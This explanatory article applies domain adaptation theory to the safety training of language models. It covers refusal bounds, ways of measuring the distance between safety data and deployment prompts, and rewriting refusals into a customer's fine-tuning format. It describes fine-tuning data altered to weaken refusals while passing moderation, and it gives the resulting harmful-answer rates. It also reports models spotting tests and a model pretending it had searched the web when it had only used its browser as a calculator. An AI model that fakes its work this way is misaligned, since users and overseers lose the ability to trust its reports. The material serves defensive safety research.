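The argument relies on counting errors. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) replaced the divergence with a "discrepancy distance" that works for other losses. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) notes that the 2009 paper's main bound still needs a symmetric, bounded loss that obeys the triangle inequality. The log loss used to train language models is neither symmetric nor bounded, so the bound applies to the finished model's decisions to answer or refuse, not directly to its training loss.

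### Two rules that fit the same training data

Suppose a company is building a mathematics tutor. Half of the training data are harmless word problems paired with answers, and the other half are harmful requests in plain sentences paired with refusals. In use, every prompt is a word problem, and 10% are harmful.

A class might contain only two rules, "refuse if harmful" and "refuse if plain". Neither makes errors on the training data, because every harmful prompt there is plain and every harmless one is a word problem. On the target, the first rule is still always right, but the second never refuses anything, so it gets 10% of the prompts wrong.

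The two rules never disagree on the source and disagree on 10% of the target, so ½D = 0.1. "Refuse if harmful" makes no errors on the source or the target, so λ = 0. Both rules have zero source error, so the bound for each is 0 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. This equals the target error of "refuse if plain" and is 0.1 too high for "refuse if harmful". No bound built from these three quantities could be lower for one rule than for the other, since both have the same source error.

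Reweighting cannot separate the two rules, because both have zero loss on every training example and therefore zero weighted loss under any weights. Standard importance weights would make things worse by giving a third rule, "answer everything", a weighted error of zero as well. Harmless word problems make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, so each gets a weight of 1.8. Plain harmful requests do not occur in the target, so each gets a weight of zero, which removes every refusal from the training data.

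### What rewriting adds

Now suppose the company rewrites some of the harmful requests as word problems and keeps the refusals as their labels. Even if these examples make up only 1% of the training data, "refuse if plain" gets that 1% wrong, while "refuse if harmful" still gets everything right. A model trained to minimize error will therefore learn "refuse if harmful". The correctly labeled rewrites add information about inputs the old data didn't cover, which no reweighting of the old data can do. Once the rewrites exist, weighting can correct their proportion.

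The table shows how the bound changes as the company rewrites more of the harmful half. The joint error λ is zero in every row.

| Harmful word problems, share of training data | Source error of "refuse if plain" | ½D | Bound for "refuse if harmful" | Its true target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 40% | 0% |

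Going from 0% to 1% determines which rule training chooses, but it lowers the bound for the right rule only from 10% to 9%. The improvement comes almost entirely from the source error, because the wrong rule now makes errors on the source data, and hardly any comes from the change in divergence. A developer who judged the rewrite only by how much closer it brought the two distributions would think it had achieved very little.

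In the last row, rewriting all the harmful requests makes the right rule easier to identify in training, but the bound rises to 40%. This happens because the divergence counts a gap in either direction, and the rules now disagree more often in training than in use. The proof requires only the other direction, where disagreement is more common on the target, so a one-sided version of D would be zero in this row. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly argues that, in methods that push two distributions together, penalizing the distance between them is often wasteful, and that how much of the target's range the source covers matters more. For safety data, this suggests making sure that refusals occur in every format the model will receive before adjusting the exact proportions.

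Rewriting is harder than the example suggests, because a real language model can represent many more than two rules. One is "refuse if plain, and also refuse these 50 word problems", which fits a training set with 50 rewritten requests perfectly but fails on nearly all new ones. The rewritten requests might also share a stock phrase that real users won't write, and the model could learn to refuse only when it sees that phrase. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also prove a bound for training on a mixture of source and target examples, which bears on how many rewritten requests are enough.

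We don't know how often language models learn a rule like "refuse if plain". The multiple-choice experiments come close to showing that some do, since training on open-ended questions did little to make models choose the safe option.

### A large bound does not predict failure

The bound is an upper limit on the error, so a high value leaves failure possible but does not predict it. The bound is often high for reasons that have little to do with how the trained model will behave.

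One reason is that D takes the worst pair of models in the class, including models that training would never produce. If we add "answer everything" to the two rules above and keep the original training data, ½D rises from 0.1 to 0.5, because the new rule disagrees with "refuse if plain" on 50% of the source and none of the target. Yet the new rule gets half of the training data wrong, so no sensible training run would produce it.

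A richer class H generally gives a larger divergence. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the extremes. The divergence is always zero if H contains only the rules "always yes" and "always no", and it becomes the total variation distance if H contains every possible rule. That distance is at its maximum whenever the two distributions share no inputs. A large language model is much closer to the second extreme. One partial remedy, called localization, is to compare only models that already do well on the source.

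A large divergence between the source (training) and target distributions can be harmless. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives an example with threshold rules, which label inputs "yes" on one side of a cut-off and "no" on the other. The source is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the target between 0 and 1. The bound on target error includes half the divergence, which here is 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. But the source covers the whole target at half the density, so a rule's target error is at most twice its source error, and zero if its source error is zero. Source examples also reduce the target error at the same rate as target examples would, up to a constant factor.

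The same reasoning explains the 1% row in the table. The wrong rule's target error there is ten times its source error, so driving the source error to zero eliminates the rule. With no rewritten examples, the wrong rule has zero source error, so the ratio is infinite and a low source error can't rule it out. A bound that multiplies the source error by this ratio can therefore reflect the value of a few rewritten examples, while a bound that adds the divergence to the source error barely changes. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) calls the belief that transfer must fail when the divergence is not negligible "overly pessimistic".

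An early experiment suggests the same thing. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, the 2006 paper with the first version of the bound, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the words.

| Representation | Training loss | Estimated divergence (maximum 2) | Target error |
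|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Projection learned from unlabelled text in both fields | 0.070 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

With the original features, the two kinds of text were almost perfectly distinguishable, yet the tagger was correct about three quarters of the time. The random projection made the texts look alike by discarding information the tagger needed, and its error more than doubled. The learned projection did best, with a low divergence and a fairly low training loss, so the divergence is worth reducing if the model can still do the task. The comparison involves one task and a linear classifier, but it shows that divergence alone is a poor predictor of error.

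The sampling term is a separate problem. For the two-rule class, v is 1, and with 5,000 prompts from each side and δ = 0.05 the term is about 0.27, more than the 0.1 it accompanies. In their 2010 paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues worked with product reviews and linear classifiers over 1,600 words and phrases, for which v is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each product category, the term is about 9.7, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that they have far too little data for meaningful numbers. But when they tested on clothing reviews, training on more distant product categories gave higher errors, as the theory predicts. For language models, too, it seems safer to use the bound to compare sets of training data than to predict an error rate.

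### What the joint error means for safety training

The third term, λ, is easy to overlook because nobody can calculate it from unlabelled prompts. Redko and colleagues call it the non-estimable term. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues explain that estimating it takes labelled target data, and anyone with enough of that data would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. They assumed λ was negligible for product reviews, since words of praise mean much the same for books and for kitchen equipment.

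Safety policies can differ more than that. The hospital's nurses, for example, need sedative doses that the public chatbot withholds. Suppose the prompts have the same distribution in both places, so D is zero, and 10% of them are questions about these doses. A model that sees only the question must treat it the same way in both places, so it will be wrong in one of them. λ is therefore 0.1, and a model that follows the public policy perfectly gets 10% of the hospital's prompts wrong. Matching the inputs can't reduce this error, because they already match.

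The hospital could instead begin each conversation with a line explaining who the users are. One model can then follow both policies, so λ can fall to zero. But the divergence rises, because the prompts now differ and some models in the class will react to the extra line in different ways. The hospital still needs training examples of how to respond when the line is present, unless the model has learned this from other data.

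Rewriting can also raise λ by accident. Suppose a developer has a program turn the request for help reading a flatmate's messages into a word problem: "Maya's phone has a four-digit passcode. At five seconds per attempt, how long would it take to try every code?" The rewrite has lost the harmful purpose, so the right response is now 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. If the program keeps the original refusal, the training data contain a wrong label. If problems like this make up 5% of both the training data and the target, a model must either contradict their training labels or follow them and refuse harmless arithmetic, so λ is at least 0.05. A developer should therefore check each rewritten request against the policy again instead of copying the old response.

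For changes of format alone, λ is probably small. Any single model's combined error on the two distributions is an upper limit on λ for a class that contains that model. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 4% of the multiple-choice safety questions wrong and none of the open ones, so λ is at most about 0.04 for its class. This limit may not hold for classes of smaller models, but it suggests that the weak ones failed because their training did not exclude the wrong rule, rather than because no single model of their class could do well on both formats.

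### When making inputs look alike backfires

Many methods try to shrink the divergence by training a network whose internal features look the same for source and target inputs. This reduces the first two terms of the bound if the network also does well on the source. But λ also depends on the features, and Zhao and colleagues give a short example in which matching them across domains raises λ from 0 to 1.

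Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 in the right half of that range. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 in the left half. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is right on every input. Shifting the source up by one and the target down by one makes both fill the range from 0 to 1, so the divergence between them is zero. But the source and target now have opposite labels at every point. Any rule is wrong on exactly one of them at each point, so its source and target errors always add up to 1, and the better a model does on the source, the worse it does on the target. The shift has erased the one feature that distinguished the two cases, just as removing the explanatory line would in the hospital's prompts.

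Problems also arise when the proportion of refusals differs. In the mathematics tutor's original training data, the correct response is a refusal for 50% of prompts, but in use it is a refusal for only 10%. If the model's features have the same distribution in both, it must refuse equally often in both. Whatever rate it settles on, its errors on the two sides add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

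R<sub>S</sub>(h) + R<sub>T</sub>(h) ≥ ½(d<sub>label</sub> − d<sub>feature</sub>)².

Here d<sub>label</sub> is the distance between the source and target label distributions, and d<sub>feature</sub> is the distance between their feature distributions. Each is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the limit applies when d<sub>label</sub> is at least as large as d<sub>feature</sub>. For the tutor with perfectly matched features, the theorem gives a limit of about 7%, which is much weaker than the simple count, but it also covers partial matching, where the simple count no longer applies. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) stresses that the limit holds for any algorithm, and concludes that methods which only match features and minimize the source error are flawed when the label proportions differ.

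Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in networks trained to recognize handwritten and photographed digits. Training also adjusted the networks' features to mislead a classifier that was learning to identify each image's dataset. In four transfers between datasets, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations, then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The datasets contain different proportions of each digit, so the theorem gives reason to expect this decline. The results don't prove that the differing proportions caused it, although further runs on deliberately unbalanced datasets showed a similar pattern.

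These results concern internal features, whereas rewriting changes text, but the same reasoning applies. Safety data typically consist of requests to refuse, and fine-tuning data of requests to answer. If a developer matched the two sets until nothing distinguished them, no model could refuse one and answer the other. The rewrite should therefore copy the format of the fine-tuning data but leave the harmful content recognizable.

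### What no algorithm can do without target labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what an algorithm would need to avoid these difficulties when it has labelled source examples and unlabelled inputs from the target. It considers three assumptions that might help: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, meaning that the labelling rule is the same for source and target.

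| Assumptions that hold | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, even with ordinary training on the source |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |

For each "no", they construct distributions on which every algorithm fails for some labelling rule. However many examples the algorithm receives, its target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

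A model can also fail when the divergence is small, which is more surprising. Suppose 100 source points and 100 target points alternate along a line, every source point is labeled 0, every target point is labeled 1, and the class consists of threshold rules. Any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of both kinds, so ½D is only 0.01. Covariate shift also holds, but only trivially, because no point belongs to both distributions and so no point has two different labels. Yet a threshold rule that labels every source point correctly gets at least 99% of the target points wrong, and λ is 0.99.

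Few long prompts recur word for word, so almost any labels in the safety data and in deployment are consistent with a single labelling rule. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues make this argument about large domains in general. For safety data, the assumption that one rule covers both becomes useful only when combined with a claim about which prompts are alike, such as "a change of format doesn't change whether the request is harmful".

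The proofs construct two situations that the algorithm cannot tell apart. In a simple version, one policy requires the mathematics tutor to refuse harmful word problems, while another, perhaps written for a supervised toxicology course, requires it to answer them. The original training data and the unlabelled prompts are the same in both situations, and λ is zero in both because, for each policy, one of the two rules fits perfectly. Whatever the tutor does with the harmful word problems, its errors under the two policies add up to 10% of prompts.

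Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, a developer knows the policy, and can supply a target label, or something close to one, by writing a refusal for a harmful word problem. A single such label rules out the toxicology policy. A pretrained language model may also have learned enough about harm to extend refusals to word problems without being shown. The theorems don't rule this out, but they imply that any such success comes from that earlier knowledge and not from the safety data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows how important such knowledge is. Even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of those examples can be unlabelled.

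Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show that reweighting the source to resemble the target "cannot be trusted" without target labels. Their example uses threshold rules that assign label 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Source inputs fill the range from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target consists only of inputs above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of the source. Weighted training concentrates on the inputs above 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1.

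Weighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, as they are in the source, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. In this simple version, the second case changes the labelling rule, as at the hospital, but in the proof, source and target points alternate so that covariate shift holds in both cases. The divergence is the same in both, and λ is small, at 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. One correctly labelled target input above 0.9 would distinguish the two cases.

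## How can the distance between safety data and deployment inputs be measured?

The divergence D in the bound depends on the worst pair of models in a class, and nobody can search through every model that a language model could become. Ben-David and colleagues therefore proposed a computable substitute, which is to train a classifier to guess which of two collections each prompt came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the collections are alike in the features it can use.

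### Estimating the distance with a classifier

1. Take equal numbers of safety prompts and deployment prompts. The right responses aren't needed.
2. Label every safety prompt 0 and every deployment prompt 1.
3. Train a classifier on part of this data to predict the labels.
4. On the remaining prompts, find the share of safety prompts and the share of deployment prompts that it gets wrong. The balanced error e is the average of the two.

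The estimated distance is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. At e = 0.25 the distance is 1. In the 2006 experiment, the distance between financial news and biomedical abstracts was 1.80, close to the maximum of 2, which means the classifier was wrong 5% of the time.

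The formula measures how differently one rule can behave on the two collections. The classifier labels a larger share of the deployment prompts than of the safety prompts as "deployment". The difference between those shares is 1 − 2e, and the distance is twice that difference. D has the same form but uses a richer set of rules, each of which checks whether two particular models disagree on a prompt.

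Sampling error aside, the estimate is only a lower limit on D, because the trained classifier may not be the best one available, and even the best one may not express every disagreement between two models. The bound requires an upper limit on D, and Ben-David and colleagues note that computing one is intractable even for linear classifiers. A large estimate therefore shows that the collections differ, but they may also differ when the estimate is small.

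The experiment with product reviews used this estimate to measure distances. For books and DVDs, the distance to clothing was enough by itself to put the error bound well above 50%, the error rate of guessing, so only the ranking of the categories was informative. The experiment had one target and at most four sources, so it is modest evidence that the distance can rank training sets.

Running the same procedure on two random halves of one collection is also useful, because it shows what result the method gives when there is no underlying difference.

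### Cosine similarity and kernel distances

A measure that takes less compute is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of one safety prompt and one deployment prompt, with each prompt represented as a vector, usually from a model's internal activations. It also gives each safety example its own score, which is convenient for selecting data.

The average cosine can hide large differences between the two collections, though. If all vectors have length 1, the average over all pairs equals the dot product of the two mean vectors, so differences that leave the means unchanged do not affect it. Suppose half of the safety prompts lie at (0.5, 0.87) and half at (0.5, −0.87), while three quarters of the deployment prompts lie at (1, 0) and the rest at (−1, 0). Both means are (0.5, 0). The average cosine is 0.25 within each collection and 0.25 between them, although they have no point in common.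 A classifier that answers "deployment" when the first coordinate exceeds 0.75 misclassifies only the deployment prompts at (−1, 0). Its balanced error is 0.125, which gives a distance of 1.5.

Real prompts show a similar contrast. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. In the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity was 0.751 within a dataset and 0.662 across datasets, a fairly small gap. Yet a linear classifier trained on such activations identified the correct dataset for 89.1% of prompts.

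Kernel distances sit between the two. The usual one is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from one collection, y and y′ from the other, and k scores the similarity of two prompts. Unlike a bare average cosine, this compares the similarity between collections with the similarity inside each. If k is the cosine, the result still depends only on the means. If k is a Gaussian function of the distance between vectors, the result is zero only when the two distributions of vectors are identical. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites the standard test of this kind, which Gretton and colleagues published in 2012.

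The Gaussian version requires choosing a width. If the width is too large, the measure mostly compares means again. If it is too small, each prompt counts as similar only to itself, and sampling noise hides real differences. The result also can't be read directly as an error rate, whereas the classifier distance measures how often some rule would behave differently.

None of these measures is sensitive to rare inputs. Suppose 99% of deployment prompts match the safety data exactly and 1% use a new format. The classifier distance then cannot exceed 0.02, even if the model answers every harmful request in that format.

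### When formatting alone separates the prompts

The opposite error is also easy to make. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It flagged 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, along with between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests. For the scheming tests, the rate was 99.99%, which together with the 5.38% gives a balanced error of 2.7% and a distance of about 1.89. The model's written reasoning relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

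A distance of 1.89 is of little use by itself for predicting refusals. The distance is the same whether a model has learned "refuse if harmful" or "refuse if plain", but only the second rule fails when the layout changes.

Fomin's experiments suggest that real classifiers fall somewhere in between. They tested linear classifiers that detect malicious prompts, not refusals by a language model. Accuracy on a dataset was lower when training excluded that dataset entirely, but the size of the drop varied widely. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. The datasets were easy to tell apart, but they were not equally hard to transfer to.

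Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing random directions changed almost nothing. If the 16 directions had carried only formatting, accuracy should have stayed the same or improved. The effect varied by dataset, and accuracy rose by 21.4 points on attacks hidden in emails but fell by 34.4 points on attacks against tool-using agents. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps identify malicious prompts, so a developer can't simply strip out "format" and measure what remains.

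Writing the same harmful requests in both formats and counting refusals tests the model's behaviour more directly than measuring the distance does. Because the content stays fixed, a consistent difference in refusals suggests that the format is the cause. The test requires a few hundred prompts and access to the model.

### Can the choice of representation reverse a ranking?

Suppose a company compares two candidate safety sets for its mathematics tutor. Set A has word problems about the wrong kinds of harm, and set B has plain requests about the right kinds. A classifier that uses only layout might have an error e of 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B, giving distances of 0 and 1.8. A classifier that uses only topic could reverse these distances.

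In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained models on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. A judge compared the models' answers with those of a model trained on prompts like the test prompts. MAUVE, an embedding-based similarity measure, was 0.96 between random samples of the same data.

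| What changed between training and test | MAUVE similarity | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% |

A change of user group was a smaller shift than a change of time as measured by MAUVE, but the models lost twice as many comparisons after it. The experimental design probably explains part of this, because in the time experiments both models trained on data from the same early months, while in the other experiments their data came from separate groups.

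A second measure, the Δ-score, ranked two kinds of shift differently depending on the model. A score of 0.5 means no shift, and lower scores mean more. Shift between user groups was larger than shift between time periods with Llama3-8B (0.467 against 0.496), but smaller with Qwen2.5-7B (0.469 against 0.418). These differences are about as large as the typical variation between individual settings, so the reversal may be partly noise. But within the time experiments, similarity fell and losses tended to rise as the time between training and use grew. Distances seem more reliable for comparing datasets that differ in the same way than for comparing different kinds of shift.

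The theory supports using a representation from the model that the developer intends to train, because D depends on the rules that this model could learn. The developer still has to choose a layer and token position. Fomin's classifier caught 65% of the harmful requests in one dataset when it read the last token before the answer, and 43% when it read the last token of the user's message. For the email attacks, it caught 29% at the first position and 71% at the second. It seems sensible to compute the distance in several representations and distrust any ranking that depends on only one of them.

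### Where can a sample of deployment inputs come from?

All these measures need deployment prompts, and the best source is the traffic of a model already in use. Privacy rules limit who can see that traffic and which parts they can see. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the programming interface (API). In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that analysed about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR. The pilot also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Companies that fine-tune a model typically reach it through an API, so these samples probably miss much of the traffic needed to match safety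 data to their products.

A laboratory can also replay old conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. The GPT-5.2 detector flagged 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The distance is about 0.005 when measured with that detector, although a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets might find a larger distance.

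They used the replays to forecast how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts from a set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, were correct in 7. But for GPT-5.4, across all 20 categories, forecasts from the replays were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

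The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the change in users' prompts between two models would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. Prompts sent to the earlier model were thus a decent sample of those sent to the later one, at least for one company's chat product.

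Outsiders have to rely on public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to recent OpenAI models. Although the data was old, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were within a factor of about three of the actual rates on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with tools and long tasks than for other failures. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and a public sample can't represent uses that barely existed when it was collected.

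### Rare requests and changing traffic

Even a very large log may contain few of the requests that matter. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed help with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 replies, so finding 1,000 such cases would take a sample of over six million replies. Sheahan and Carroll point out that an event needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

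Harmful requests that the model refused should be more common, but a developer would normally find them with a classifier, which will miss requests in unfamiliar forms. The safety data lack those same requests, so the resulting sample would look closer to the safety data than the full set of such requests is. Comparing the safety data with all traffic avoids this selection bias but mostly measures the difference between harmful and ordinary requests.

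Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling with importance weights. This is the favourable direction for importance weighting, because the oversampled conversations get weights below 1. The method cannot add kinds of request that are missing from the log. Sheahan (2026) observes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

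Deployment inputs also change over time. In a small manual comparison, Seegmiller and Preum found that later WildChat prompts tended to be longer and to include more formatting instructions. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation, but Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent traffic is probably the best guide. People seeking harmful help also adapt to refusals, so better safety training will itself change the harmful requests that follow, and that change won't appear in logs from before the release.

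### How do unrecorded differences bias the estimates?

Even a good sample of prompts leaves out some of what distinguishes source from target. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) describe variables that are outside the text, such as who wrote it, and variables that are in the text but are lost when a model turns it into a vector.

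In the earlier example, exam-style requests make up 1% of the safety data and 50% of the target, and the model mishandles all of these but handles plain requests correctly. If the representation captures topic but not layout, and the topics match, the two collections look identical in that representation. The classifier distance is then 0 and every importance weight is 1, so the estimated target error is 1%, while the true error is 50%.

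Lin and colleagues bound this kind of bias:

|bias| ≤ ρ · C<sub>Y</sub> · C<sub>D</sub> · σ · ν.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error when predicting the model's loss from the representation | 0.0995 |
| ν | Square root of the mean squared weight, computed from the representation | 1 |
| C<sub>Y</sub> | Square root of the share of σ² that the omitted variables explain | 1 |
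| C<sub>D</sub> | Square root of the proportional rise in the mean squared weight once they are included | 4.92 |
| ρ | Correlation between the resulting errors in the predicted loss and in the weights | 1 |

The product is 0.49, which equals the gap between 1% and 50%. The true mean squared weight is the d<sub>2</sub> of 25.25 calculated earlier, but it falls to 1 when computed from the representation. An omitted variable causes bias only if it affects both the weights and the model's errors. If the model handled exam-style requests as well as plain ones, C<sub>Y</sub> and the bias would both be 0.

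Missing information also causes problems for domain adaptation bounds. If a representation omits a prompt's layout, the measured divergence is too small for a language model that processes the whole prompt. If the missing variable is outside the text and changes the right answer, it raises λ instead. For example, a nurse and a member of the public may need different answers to the same question about a sedative. Unlabelled prompts are not enough to detect either problem.

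The data determine σ and ν but not the other three quantities. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a feature that is known to matter, measuring how much the estimate changes, and assuming that the unknown variables are about as strong as that feature. With labelled target examples, a developer can instead work backwards from the gap between estimated and true performance.

They tested this on GPT-4.1 with original and altered competition mathematics problems. The standard correction for distribution shift overestimated performance on the altered problems, especially those that needed different reasoning. Most of the weaker representations, including that of the older model BERT, showed almost perfect overlap between the original problems and these harder ones, while GPT-4.1's own representation showed a clear difference. The test covered mathematics rather than refusal, but it suggests that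 a small, convenient embedding model may be a poor way to judge a safety set.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must answer at least a given share of requests while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. A safety team faces similar demands when it tries to limit both over-refusal and harmful answers. If the team knows only that the importance weights stay below some maximum, no procedure can reliably certify that both demands are met, however many examples the team has.

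Certification becomes possible, though still difficult, if the team sorts inputs into groups in advance and assumes that only the groups' frequencies differ between source and target. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified 583 with known weights and 8 with estimated weights, with no false certificates in either case. For safety data, the groups might be combinations of format and type of harm, but an unrecorded difference within a group would violate the assumption.

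## Does rewriting safety data to resemble the fine-tuning data work?

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a laboratory's API, the laboratory receives the dataset before training starts, so it can rewrite some refusals in that dataset's format and add them to the run. The two-rule example suggests a few such rewrites should protect refusals in that format better than many unmodified safety examples, since only the rewrites count against a rule like "refuse if plain". Researchers have tried this on seven language models. It usually worked, but its advantage over ordinary safety data ranged from very large to barely measurable.

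### Rewriting refusals in the customer's format

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Mimicking User Data* and called it Paraphrase. A second language model, such as GPT-3.5, receives four examples from the customer's dataset, a harmful request and a safe response to that request. It is instructed to write a new request and response in the style of the examples while keeping the content of the safe response. The laboratory mixes the results into the customer's data. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2025), a revised version of the paper, adds tests on GPT-3.5 and on a dataset that combines several formats.

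The experiments compared Paraphrase with two simpler choices, unmodified safety data and the 100 longest safety examples. Most experiments used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2 7B Chat for one epoch on tasks with definite answers. The main comparison used PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), with a mixing rate of 50%.

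Each task appeared in its ordinary format and in three altered formats, which simulate a customer trying to weaken the model's refusals with data that must pass a moderation filter. The altered formats keep the same harmless questions but emphasize obedience, turn the questions into free-form instructions, or do both. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any of these datasets.

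The table shows the results for PIQA. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful instructions that the fine-tuned model answered, followed by the percentage of harmful questions it answered, which come from a different test set. The original model answered 0% of the instructions and 19% of the questions.

| Safety data in the mix | Ordinary format | Emphasis on obedience | Free-form instructions | Both alterations |
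|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 14 | 8 / 25 | 64 / 75 | 80 / 79 |
| Unmodified | 0 / 3 | 25 / 24 | 43 / 56 | 77 / 88 |
| 100 longest | 0 / 12 | 18 / 33 | 35 / 60 | 73 / 77 |
| Rewritten | 0 / 11 | 0.2 / 10 | 0.2 / 5 | 0.2 / 6 |

Across all three tasks, models trained with rewritten data answered at most 0.2% of the harmful instructions. They answered between 3% and 19% of the harmful questions, never more than the original model did. An automatic classifier graded the responses and agreed with a human on 92.5% of a sample of 120, so grading errors can't explain differences as large as 77% versus 0.2%.

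Other models gave similar results. With both alterations, Llama-3 8B answered 55% of the harmful instructions after training with unmodified safety data and 0.2% after training with rewritten data. At a mixing rate of 10%, GPT-3.5 answered none of the harmful instructions in any format after training with rewritten data, but with unmodified data it answered 24% and 12% in two of the formats. When Eiras and colleagues divided PIQA equally among the three altered formats, Llama-2 answered 54% of the harmful questions with unmodified safety data and 4% with rewritten data. The rewriting model evidently produced refusals in all three formats.

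The revised paper leaves the earlier mitigation results almost unchanged. The 2024 preprint mistakenly repeated the MMLU figures in the HellaSwag row for training without safety data. The revised paper corrects that row for harmful instructions but still repeats the MMLU figures for harmful questions. The error affects none of the numbers above.

### Why 1% of rewritten data could beat 50% of unmodified data

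Eiras and colleagues also varied the share of safety data on PIQA from 1% to 50%. In most cases, a 1% share of rewritten safety data brought the rate on harmful instructions below 5%. With both alterations, neither unmodified safety data nor the longest examples brought the rate below 40% at any share.

The two-rule example predicts the direction of this result, but not that 1% would be enough, because a language model could instead memorize a few exceptions and keep the wrong rule for everything else.

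This is more surprising in absolute numbers. PIQA has 16,113 training examples, so 1% of a full run is about 160 refusals. But for the two formats with free-form instructions, the researchers trained on only 1% of the dataset, about 160 examples, so a 1% share would be just one or two rewritten refusals. If so few really were enough, the model must have relied mostly on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

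Unmodified safety data sometimes made the model less safe. It raised the rate on harmful instructions from 8% to 25% on PIQA with an emphasis on obedience, and from 7.5% to 28% on the dataset that combined the three altered formats. A possible explanation is that when plain refusals are mixed with answers in an altered format, the format perfectly predicts the right response. Without plain refusals, the model has no such contrast to learn. This explanation fits the two-rule example, but nobody has tested it.

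Another result is harder to explain. Llama-3 answered none of the harmful instructions in PIQA's ordinary format after fine-tuning without safety data, but 39% after fine-tuning with the 100 longest examples. Unmodified safety data did not have this effect.

### Where rewriting did not help

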